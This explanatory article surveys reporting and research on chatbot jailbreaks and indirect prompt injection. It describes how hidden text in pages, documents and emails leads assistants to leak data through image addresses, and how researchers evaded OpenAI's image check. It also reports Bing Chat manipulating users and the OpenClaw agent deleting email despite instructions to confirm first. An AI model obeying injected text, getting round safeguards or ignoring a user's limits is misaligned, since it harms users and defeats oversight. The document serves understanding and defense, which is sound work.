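# Lily Hay Newman's reporting on jailbreaks and prompt injection

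## Who is Lily Hay Newman, and what attacks does she report on?

Lily Hay Newman is a senior writer at the technology magazine WIRED, where she covers information security, digital privacy and hacking. Her reporting includes attacks on artificial intelligence, in which people get chatbots to break their makers' rules or a stranger slips instructions to an AI system that is working for someone else. She covered security, privacy and hacking before chatbots became a mass product, and SXSW's 2019 speaker biography, *Lily Hay Newman*, lists her as a WIRED staff writer on those subjects. Earlier, she was a technology reporter at the online magazine Slate and the staff writer for Future Tense, a project of Slate, the think tank New America Foundation and Arizona State University. Her work has also appeared in Gizmodo, Fast Company, IEEE Spectrum and Popular Mechanics.

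### One stream of text

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on text to continue or answer the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. So are agents, which connect an LLM to tools and accounts so that it can take actions as well as answer.

When someone uses a product of this kind, the model receives text from several sources. The company that built the product writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the user normally doesn't see. The user types a request, and the software around the model may then fetch outside material, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. The software joins all this text, cuts it into tokens (short fragments of text, each with its own number) and passes the numbers to the model as a single sequence. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the answer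 is complete. It has no separate input for commands, so it processes the developer's instructions and text from a stranger's web page in the same way.

Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the web framework Django, illustrated the consequence with a translation app in a late-2023 interview with RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts. The app's developer writes a fixed instruction to translate English into French. The app adds each user's text to the end of that instruction and sends the result to the model. If the text is "The shop opens at nine", the model returns that sentence in French. But if a user writes that they have changed their mind and want a poem about a pirate, the app may well return the poem instead of the translation the developer intended.

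The model received a text containing two requests, and answering the later one is a reasonable way to continue the text, so nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The developer knows that everything after the colon is material to translate, but the only indication the model has is the wording of the first line, which the later sentence contradicts. The app cannot simply reject any text that contains instructions, because people want to translate recipes, safety notices and business letters, which are full of them.

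An obvious remedy, which developers already use, is to mark where each author's text begins and ends. Chat models have reserved tokens for this, such as one that opens the user's turn and another that opens the model's, but an attacker can try to forge them. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a collection on his weblog, Willison relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's August 2024 warning that software that prepares text for LLMs often converts a typed-out copy of a marker into the actual reserved token. Willison tested this with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, the characters that spell out the marker for the model's turn became a single reserved token, number 32001. With a stricter setting, they became six ordinary tokens with no special role. A careful developer can therefore block forged markers, though many programs did not.

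Genuine markers do not guarantee that the model will follow the developer's text either, because they are only more tokens in the same sequence. Any priority the model gives to that text is learned in training. OpenAI set out to strengthen this priority with a technique called the instruction hierarchy, which it first applied to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024. One day after the release, Willison posted a counterexample by Pliny the Prompter, a well-known breaker of chatbots. The system prompt again asked the model to translate from English to French. Pliny wrote text that made the user's input appear to have already ended, then set a new rule and asked for a haiku in English. The security researcher Johann Rehberger examined the same model over the following weekend and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". GPT-4o mini is now an old model, but the point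 still applies because training can make a learned preference much stronger without making it a barrier.

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix by comparing it to an old flaw in AT&T's telephone network. In the 1960s, callers could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone, because the network sent its control signals along the same path as voices. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but these measures stopped only some tricks and didn't fix the cause. The solution was a new standard, Signaling System 7, which moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s, so sounds played into a phone could no longer control the network. Schneier finds the same cause in SQL injection, an attack in which someone hides database commands in what should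 be plain data, such as a name typed into a web form.

Schneier argues that LLMs cannot yet adopt the telephone network's fix, separating data from commands, because mixing the two is much of what makes them useful. People want a model to behave differently depending on what it reads. Someone who pastes in a style guide and a draft expects the model to edit the draft according to the guide, although both are just pasted text. Schneier overstates the point slightly when he writes that LLMs "self-modify" in response to input. Training data changes a model lastingly, but a document it reads during a conversation changes only the output that follows. His argument still holds, since one bad output may be all an attacker needs. He expects that some researcher will eventually find a way to separate data from commands.

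### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Vendors give their models guardrails, which include any training, filter or rule intended to stop a model from producing or doing something forbidden. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails forbid. The user is the attacker, and the target is the vendor's rules. Willison told RedMonk that his favorite jailbreak asked ChatGPT to play the user's late grandmother, who used to murmur the secrets of the napalm factory at bedtime. ChatGPT supplied a recipe, but the trick had stopped working by the time of the interview.

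Prompt injection occurs when a model treats untrusted text as instructions, against the wishes of its developer or user. The pirate poem is a mild case in which the user typed the text. In indirect prompt injection, someone else puts the text in material that the model reads, such as a web page, email or document. For example, a hotel could hide an instruction on its website to call the hotel the best in town. A traveler who asks the translation app for an English version of the site has done nothing unusual and may never find out. The same flaw produced the pirate poem, but here it works against the user.

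People were already trying this in 2023. According to Willison, some had added lines to their online biographies asking AI systems to describe them as experts in time travel, hoping that a chatbot with web search would repeat the claim. He also expected sellers of camping gear to hide text on their pages so that shopping assistants would list their tent first, a successor to search engine optimization. He worried most about personal assistants with access to email, because anyone could send a message asking the assistant to find password reset links, forward them to the sender and delete the evidence. Willison said at the time that he knew of demonstrations of such attacks, but of no one who had lost money to one.

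Willison distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection because they do different kinds of harm, so defenses against them have to meet different standards. A successful jailbreak embarrasses the vendor and gives the user something that Willison thinks a determined person could have found elsewhere. A successful injection against an assistant with private data leaks that data permanently. Vendors fight jailbreaks mainly by training models to refuse, which works most of the time but isn't enough against a persistent attacker. If a defense stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers also share what works, so one success can quickly lead to thousands.

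The claim about data seems right. The claim that jailbreaks do limited damage was easier to defend in 2023, because it depends on models offering little beyond what a search engine would turn up. As models become able to do skilled work, a jailbroken one can do work as well as provide information, and the harm then falls on outsiders as well as on the vendor's reputation. That weakens the case for treating jailbreaks as the lesser problem. Jailbreaks and prompt injection still have different victims, though, so the distinction between them holds.

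Other writers distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection differently, or barely distinguish them. Willison popularized the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, after a Twitter user had used it that May, and he reserves it for attacks on applications that mix trusted instructions with untrusted text. Meta used it differently in December 2023, when it released Purple Llama, a collection of safety tools for developers. Willison complained to RedMonk that a 27-page document in the release mentioned prompt injection once and defined it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is closer to a jailbreak. Schneier uses the term more broadly than Willison. His examples include malicious instructions in a model's training data and a customer who got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1. The dealership case could also be called a jailbreak, because a user got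 the company's chatbot to ignore the company's rules.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave another definition of prompt injection in October 2024. A document about its new models, which Willison quotes, describes it as an attack in which "a malicious user feeds instructions to a model". Read literally, that excludes the hotel, the tent seller and the sender of the hostile email, none of whom is the user. But in the same passage, Anthropic advises people who let Claude operate a computer to restrict its internet access to the domains they need. That precaution makes most sense if the danger comes from other people's web pages, so the definition is narrower than the threat Anthropic had in mind.

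Some attacks would blur any distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection. A user can paste in a stranger's prompt without knowing what it does, and so become the victim of hostile text they entered themselves. An injected instruction may also use jailbreaking techniques to get past the model's training. When a news story uses either term, it helps to check who wrote the hostile text and who it could harm.

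### Who wrote what

WIRED has covered both jailbreaks and prompt injection, though not all of the coverage is by Newman. Two articles carry her byline. One, from 2023, is about Microsoft's AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. The other, from 2026, is about IronCurtain, a design for keeping AI agents under control. Both are mainly about people on the defending side, but two articles are too few to show whether she prefers that subject.

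Matt Burgess, a WIRED colleague who sometimes shares a byline with Newman, wrote the magazine's October 2024 story about Imprompter, an attack that extracts personal details from a user's chats. Willison linked to the story at the time and names Burgess as its only author. Readers could easily attribute it to Newman because the two writers share a beat.

It is less certain who wrote WIRED's January 2025 report on jailbreak tests of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Tangermann's article for the news site Futurism, *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, credits WIRED with spotting the research first but doesn't name a reporter. Burgess and Newman shared the byline on another DeepSeek story that week, published on January 27, about the company's app sending American users' data to China. A joint byline on the jailbreak report is therefore plausible but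 unconfirmed, so it is safest to call it "WIRED's report".

This account is based on the underlying research and other people's descriptions of the coverage, not on the text of the WIRED articles. It therefore covers what Newman reported on and how well the research holds up, but includes very little about how she worded her stories, which caveats she included or how much space she gave to each side. It does not attribute WIRED's other stories on prompt injection to her, for lack of evidence that she wrote them.

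## What did the reporting on chatbot jailbreaks show?

### Microsoft's red team

Newman's August 2023 article was about Microsoft's AI red team, which was formed in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. In its early years, the team looked for ordinary software flaws and for inputs that would fool machine-learning models. Its work expanded as the products did, and by October 2024 it had tested more than 100 of them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned.

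A conventional red team looks for security holes, such as a way to steal data. Microsoft's team also looks for harmful output, because a chatbot can do damage even when nobody attacks it. In one operation, team members posed as users in distress, including people who spoke of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would reply. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without stating their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and counted the men and women. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone extracts it on purpose. Harmful output is also harder to assess than a security hole, which a tester can usually reproduce and rate. A tester who gets one harmful reply doesn't know how often the model would give it, or why, and people may disagree about whether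 it is harmful.

Much academic work on jailbreaks computes attacks using gradients, which measure how small changes to an input alter a model's output. This takes a lot of computing and usually requires full access to the model, which most vendors don't give. The Microsoft team found that simple attacks written by hand often worked as well, and sometimes better. One reason is that a product has more parts than its model, and an attacker can pick the weakest. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when they were in a picture. In a video-processing service, the vulnerability was an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program.

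The team's last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They therefore aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, through repeated rounds of attack and repair. The theorem doesn't indicate how long it would take to find such a prompt. If finding one cost a million dollars, most systems would be safe from most people. In early 2025, though, the team judged that most models were still cheap to jailbreak.

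### DeepSeek R1 and the score of 100%

In January 2025, WIRED reported on a test of DeepSeek's R1 by the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco, a networking company that had bought the AI security firm Robust Intelligence. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It is also open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it themselves.

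The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of requests a model should refuse, in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. An automatic algorithm then looked for a way to get R1 to comply with each one, and it succeeded with all 50. The test cost less than $50. Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly, with an attack success rate of 96%, while Futurism reported a rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The other models fell between 36% and 96%, according to SecurityWeek.

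Cisco tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, and its algorithm supplied the jailbreaks. Fortune (2025) blurred this by describing the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, all of which R1 failed. An attack success rate is usually the share of attempted attacks that get the forbidden result, but Cisco counted the share of requests for which its algorithm found a jailbreak. The algorithm found one for every request, but R1 may have refused some versions of a request before it answered another. Cisco's post doesn't give the number of attempts per request.

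Fifty requests is also a small sample. If a share *p* of all such requests would withstand the search, the chance that a random 50 would include none of them is (1 − *p*)^50. That chance is about 36% if *p* is 2%, and about 4.5% if *p* is 6%. So, with 95% confidence, R1's true blocking rate was below about 6% for requests like HarmBench's and an attacker like Cisco's.

Llama's 96% means it blocked two of 50 requests. If two refusals fell at random among the 100 tests of the two models, both would fall on the same model about half the time, so the test gives no good reason to rank Llama above R1. The test is better evidence of a gap between R1 and o1-preview. Attacks on o1-preview succeeded 13 times in 50, so its true rate was probably between about 15% and 40%, far below R1's.

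None of this shows how much harm R1's answers could do. HarmBench counts a request for copyrighted song lyrics the same as a request for help with a crime, and an answer may be wrong or easy to find elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has since proposed recording such differences by grading each jailbreak on the capability the attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scheme to the severity scores that security teams give software flaws.

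### Other tests, and DeepSeek's own

Adversa AI, a company that sells red-team testing, tried four jailbreaks on seven models within days of Cisco's report. Its results table, in *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025), shows that all four worked on R1, on Kimi 1.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and on an experimental Gemini model from Google. Three worked on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max, and none on o1, o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four attacks are a very small sample, since a model that failed only half the time would still fail all four in one run out of 16. The results agree with Cisco's on R1 and o1, though Cisco used different attacks.

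DeepSeek's own tests are stronger evidence. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported them in *DeepSeek-R1*, a September 2025 paper in *Nature* that Security Boulevard covered in *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The team wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and randomly combined them with a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks. GPT-4o judged the answers. The team tested R1 both alone and with DeepSeek's risk control system, a separate filter that flags unsafe queries and automatically refuses them.

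| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

By the company's own count, R1 without its filter was by far the easiest of these models to jailbreak, but with the filter it produced fewer unsafe answers than o1. People who download R1 get the model without the filter. Guo and colleagues advise developers who build on open models to add a comparable filter, which leaves protection up to whoever runs the model.

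The paper also attributes R1's low score on HarmBench to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request. R1 on its own gave safe responses only 35% of the time, even without DeepSeek's jailbreaks. Copyright can explain only part of that score, because it accounts for 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests. Even if R1 had failed all 100, failures on about 40% of the set would remain unexplained.

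Cisco had a different explanation, that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" R1's safety. One reader replied under Cisco's post that DeepSeek might simply have put little effort into safety. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were built from the same base model, but R1 proved much easier to jailbreak. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, but noted that R1 had not had extensive safety training. R1's later training therefore probably mattered, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of learning to reason from the effect of limited safety training. Reasoning alone doesn't necessarily make a model easy to jailbreak, since o1, also a reasoning model, did best in Cisco's test.

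### Do these tests measure safety or obedience?

Many readers of Cisco's post rejected its premise. One called the test a "self-censorship benchmark", and others thought it served American companies by disparaging a cheap Chinese rival. Cisco had its own interest, since the post recommends third-party guardrails and mentions the company's AI Defense product. The debate became openly political in September 2025, when the US government published a test in which R1-0528, an updated R1, responded to 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates".

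Bias doesn't explain these results, though it may well have shaped how people presented them. DeepSeek had no reason to make R1 look bad, and its own figure for the model alone was 85.9%. American companies' models also did badly in the other tests. Llama scored 96% in Cisco's test, and Google's experimental model failed all four of Adversa's attacks.

The complaint about censorship is stronger. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers, but it would be useless. In DeepSeek's tests, o1 refused half of the plain questions, some of which a model could have answered safely and helpfully. Newer tests try to correct for this. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, credits models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

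Still, some refusals protect people other than the user, such as a refusal to help someone break into a hospital's network. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, told WIRED, in a comment Futurism quoted, that once companies build such a model into important systems, a jailbreak can create liability and business risk for them. A fair test of the danger would leave out harmless requests, such as those for lyrics or profanity, and concentrate on requests that could get people hurt.

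### Newer models

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, ran a similar test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism, which was an improvement on R1. Under attack, the success rate was between 98% and 100% in every domain. The quickest of the three attacks, a public jailbreak for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, took about 15 minutes of effort and worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

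Struppek and colleagues also checked whether the jailbroken model was still competent, which Cisco's score for R1 could not show. V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. That makes the result more worrying than R1's, though it doesn't show that an amateur could carry out an attack with the answers. The researchers used DeepSeek's official online service, so any filter there didn't stop them. DeepSeek could add a better filter to the service, but it can't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

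Closed models, whose vendors do not release the weights, vary widely in how well they resist attacks. In May 2026, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reported Cisco's tests of 15 of them. With a single prompt, attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation and adapt, the range was 7.89% to 88.30%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, so a good score on single prompts can be misleading. Switching on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in longer conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%, further evidence that reasoning need not weaken a model's guardrails. Conley and Chang warn that they chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters that a finished product may have, so these percentages are not estimates of real-world harm.

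*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which FAR.AI published in July, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost of finding one at more than $14,000. This measure is close to the one Microsoft's team had argued for, and it shows that some vendors have made these jailbreaks much more expensive to find.

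Narrower jailbreaks may still exist even when a universal one has a high price. In June 2026, days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted access to it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic dealt with the problem.

Jailbreaks still occasionally work on the newest models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. Real attempts are often variations on one idea and tend to fail together, so the true odds are probably lower.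 A vendor can also spot someone who keeps trying and close the account, but not if the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

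## What changes when the assistant can read and act?

An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection doesn't need an account with the assistant's vendor, so the vendor may have no account to close. If the assistant can only reply with text, the worst result is a bad answer. Once its user connects it to email, files or other software, the attacker may be able to use those too.

### From hostile text to harmful action

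The attacker first has to get the assistant to read the text. They can publish a web page that a search will find, email someone whose assistant sorts the mail, share a document, or add a comment to code that other people download. People can't see white text on a white page, but software that extracts the words usually still passes them to the model.

When the user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary, the hostile text enters the model's input along with everything else. Because the model has no separate channel for commands, it may treat the text as part of its task.

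An agent consists of an LLM and a program around it that runs the tools, as Fu, Li and colleagues explain in *Imprompter* (2024). The model can't open a mailbox itself, so it writes a command in a format that the program recognizes. When a command appears, the program pauses the model, carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. Unless the developer has added further checks, the program treats a command the same way whether the user's request or a stranger's web page led to it. The program also uses access that the user has already granted, so the attacker doesn't need a password.

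To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get it out. Email would work, but many chat windows offered a less visible route. When the model wrote the web address of an image, the user's browser fetched the image automatically. If the model had added private data to the end of the address, the browser sent that data to whoever ran the server. The image could be a single transparent pixel.

An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Krebs on Security (2026) recommends it as a rule for managing the risk. The rule is useful because removing any one of the three should prevent the theft, even if the model still follows the attacker's text. But it covers only theft, and an agent that can delete files could do damage after reading hostile text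 even if it couldn't send anything out.

### The 2023 demonstrations

The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), a paper by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues. Chatbots were only beginning to get access to the web, so the researchers built some of their own targets. One was a chat app running on OpenAI's GPT-4, with tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. The tools could not reach any real system and returned material the researchers had prepared.

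The researchers also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, using an Edge browser feature that let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. They hid instructions in pages stored on their own computer. They also ran a smaller set of tests on code-completion tools, which suggest the next lines of a program.

In one session, Bing Chat followed hidden instructions to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. It began with tomorrow's weather, moved on to the user's job and asked whether they wrote under a pen name. After the user gave a name, it urged them to follow a link with the name encoded in it. The researchers had not suggested any of these tactics. In other tests, Bing Chat offered a fake gift card to get users' account details, left *The New York Times* out of its news summaries and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

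The homemade app allowed attacks that Bing Chat's features did not. A hostile email could get the assistant to send the same instructions to other people, whose assistants might then pass them on, so the attack could spread like a computer worm. The assistant could also save part of the attack in its notes. When the researchers reset it and asked it to read the notes, the attack took effect again.

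Bing Chat's filter ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but the same sort of text worked when it came from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. They wrote that their prompts often succeeded on the first attempt, which suggests that the attacks required little skill. To avoid harming anyone, they put no hostile text on the public web, so they did not test whether a search would bring up a page containing it. They had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot, where an assistant could do more with a user's accounts. The code-completion attack became much less effective inside larger programs. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft. The systems they tested are now years out of date, but data theft, one of the harms they listed, soon became a problem in products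 people used every day.

### Imprompter

Imprompter came mostly from researchers at the University of California San Diego, including Fu, with one at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Matt Burgess covered their attack for WIRED. In the main example, a job applicant finds a prompt online that promises to improve cover letters and pastes it into a chatbot. The reply looks empty, but the browser has requested an invisible image from an address that contains the applicant's name and contact details.

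The prompt looks like a jumble of several languages, which hides its purpose. The researchers started with an English instruction and used an algorithm to replace its tokens, searching for a version that people couldn't read but still got the model to write the right command. The algorithm needs a model's weights, so they ran it on open-weight models related to those behind two products, the French company Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. They then tried the resulting prompts on the products.

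The researchers tested the attack on LeChat with 25 conversations about matters such as job and visa applications. The chatbot wrote the image command every time. About 70% of the items it sent out were personal details, though this slightly understates the attack's accuracy because the attack also collected the subject of each conversation, which counted as a miss. The chatbot sent about 41% of the personal details in the conversations, or roughly three out of seven in a typical one. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "nearly 80%", which Cluley repeated in *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data* (2024). That figure is closer to the result on the researchers' own copy of the model than to the result on LeChat.

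The same request in plain English got LeChat to write a working command only 44% of the time, so the jumbled version was more reliable as well as harder to understand. On ChatGLM, one jumbled prompt extracted nothing useful, while another extracted 63% of the personal details when its command worked.

The researchers told Mistral about the flaw on September 9, 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and fixed it four days later by no longer displaying images from outside addresses. This blocked the route for sending data out, but the model could still follow a hostile prompt. The fix was still sensible, and Willison argued in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (2024) that every chat interface should have the same restriction. The researchers contacted ChatGLM's team on September 18 and, after several more attempts, heard a month later that it had started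 work on the problem.

The attack's weak point is that someone has to paste in text they can't read. Fu and colleagues note that an attacker could put the prompt in a web page or email instead, but they used pasted prompts in their tests on the two products.

### AgentFlayer

AgentFlayer required much less cooperation from the victim. Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the AI security startup Zenity presented it at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. It includes attacks on several products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and Salesforce's Einstein. WIRED reported on the ChatGPT attack, but there is no evidence that Newman wrote the story.

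The ChatGPT attack used Connectors, a feature that lets the chatbot search a user's accounts on services such as Google Drive and GitHub. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a document with instructions in tiny white type. When the user asked for a summary, ChatGPT searched the user's Google Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use) and put them in the address of an image.

The first attempt failed because OpenAI had already added a check that blocked images from suspicious addresses. The check was based on where the image was stored, so the researchers got past it by moving the image to Microsoft's cloud storage. Anyone, including an attacker, can rent space there and log every request for the image, including the text at the end of the address. The keys appeared in that log.

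Zenity Labs called this a "0click" attack because the victim didn't have to click a link. The victim did have to upload the document, or ask about it after someone had shared it with them, but both are common. The demonstration exposed API keys from one Google Drive account. Zenity's researchers argued that data in any other connected service was also at risk, which is plausible because the same image trick would extract that data too.

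Their account explains how they got past OpenAI's existing check, but not what OpenAI changed afterward. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes a flaw the firm discovered later, in which a single click on a link could create a ChatGPT agent that had the victim's access and followed the attacker's instructions. Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it within four days.

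Repairs like these deal with one route for data to leave at a time, but some attacks don't need to send data out. Matthias Urlichs, a reader of Schneier's blog, commented under *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) that it is fairly easy to stop an assistant from sending data out, but that hidden text could also get it to leave a proposal's obvious inconsistencies out of a summary. The reply would look normal to the user.

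### Agents with more freedom

Coding agents can install software that a bad reference points to. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes an experiment by researchers at an Israeli startup, who examined 8,265 files that companies had put on their websites for LLMs to read. Of these, 120 pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when a computer ran them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed. The researchers' records showed that coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had been involved. The files contained no hostile instructions. An attacker would only have had to register a name that a trusted website already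 recommended.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, gave many more people an assistant with this kind of access. It runs on the user's own computer, and Krebs on Security describes it as most useful when it has access to everything, including the user's inbox, calendar, programs, browser and chat apps. It can also act without waiting for a request. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how OpenClaw began deleting her email in bulk although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. No attacker was involved, but the agent had enough access to do harm by failing to follow an instruction.

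### IronCurtain

Newman's 2026 article describes a defense against agents' own mistakes as well as attacks. Niels Provos, a veteran security engineer, built the open-source prototype IronCurtain after watching OpenClaw spread. Provos argues in *IronCurtain* that a model can't be trusted to enforce its own limits, since it may approve a dangerous action that it blocked before. IronCurtain therefore keeps the agent in an isolated environment, without the owner's passwords. When the agent tries to use something outside that environment, a separate program allows the action, blocks it or asks the owner.

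The owner writes the rules in plain English, for example that the agent may edit a project's files but must ask before publishing them. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* explains that an LLM translates these sentences into precise rules, which the system tests for gaps and compares with the owner's intent. Ordinary software then applies them. Yue's instruction to confirm before acting was only more text for the model to read, whereas a system like IronCurtain would make it a check that the agent could not skip.

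This control makes the assistant less convenient to use. Kaspersky's *Why AI agents need an iron curtain* warns that IronCurtain takes serious engineering skill to set up and that isolating every agent uses a lot of computing power. The early version Provos described could work with files, code repositories, web pages and Signal messages, but it had no email tools, so it couldn't have managed Yue's inbox. Owners also have to answer requests for approval. Dino Dai Zovi, who tested early versions, observed that people who get too many requests start agreeing to everything, according to *IronCurtain takes a security first approach to AI agents*. An owner can reduce the number by putting some actions, such as deleting files, out of the agent's reach. An optional feature also lets a model approve actions that the owner has clearly asked for, though Provos acknowledges that it could approve the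 wrong thing.

No one has yet shown how accurately IronCurtain turns English into rules. A mistranslated rule would give the wrong decision every time, though the owner could find and correct it. Kaspersky also doubts that the design can stop prompt injection, and Provos agrees that it can't. It can only limit the damage, and how well depends on the rules. If the rules let an agent read private files and open any web page, hostile text could still get it to send data out in a web address without breaking a rule. Stricter rules could prevent this, but the agent could then do less on its own.

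## Is prompt injection still an unsolved flaw?

Prompt injection was still unsolved in December 2026, because no vendor could guarantee that its model would ignore a stranger's instructions. Attacks on the most resistant models failed far more often than they had at the start of the year. How much that helps depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and what the agent can do when one succeeds.

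### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

On December 8, 2025, David C warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that it may never be possible to stop prompt injection completely. David C is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which doesn't publish the director's full name. The warning was for security professionals, many of whom know SQL injection well and assume prompt injection is much the same.

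SQL injection works when a website's program joins a visitor's text to a database command. A visitor who types a name, a quotation mark and a second command may get the database to run both. The remedy is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database then treats anything in the blank as a name to look up, even if the text is a valid command to delete every record.

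David C illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter's system that asks an LLM to score each applicant's CV. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The developer can label the CV as data, but the model takes in all its text as one sequence and has no separate slot where text can't act as an instruction.

Developers can still make the attack harder with filters, clearer markers and training. David C recommends some of these measures but points out that they are all attempts to add a distinction that the model's design lacks. Filters for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways.

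Schneier traced SQL injection and prompt injection to the same cause, and David C doesn't deny the resemblance. The danger is that a developer who relies on the comparison will expect an equally dependable fix. David C prefers to compare an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program with special access that can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks that access. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers an LLM "inherently confusable", so its developer should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If that risk is too great, an LLM may not be suitable for the job.

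This judgment is about current models and doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. But even a dependable fix might take years to spread. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. Safer defaults made the flaw rare in websites only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add LLMs to most of their software.

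### What the vendors say

Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), writing that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and use the sites its owner has logged in to. Nolan (2025) reported the statement for Fortune in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, along with experts' view that the risks are "a feature not a bug".

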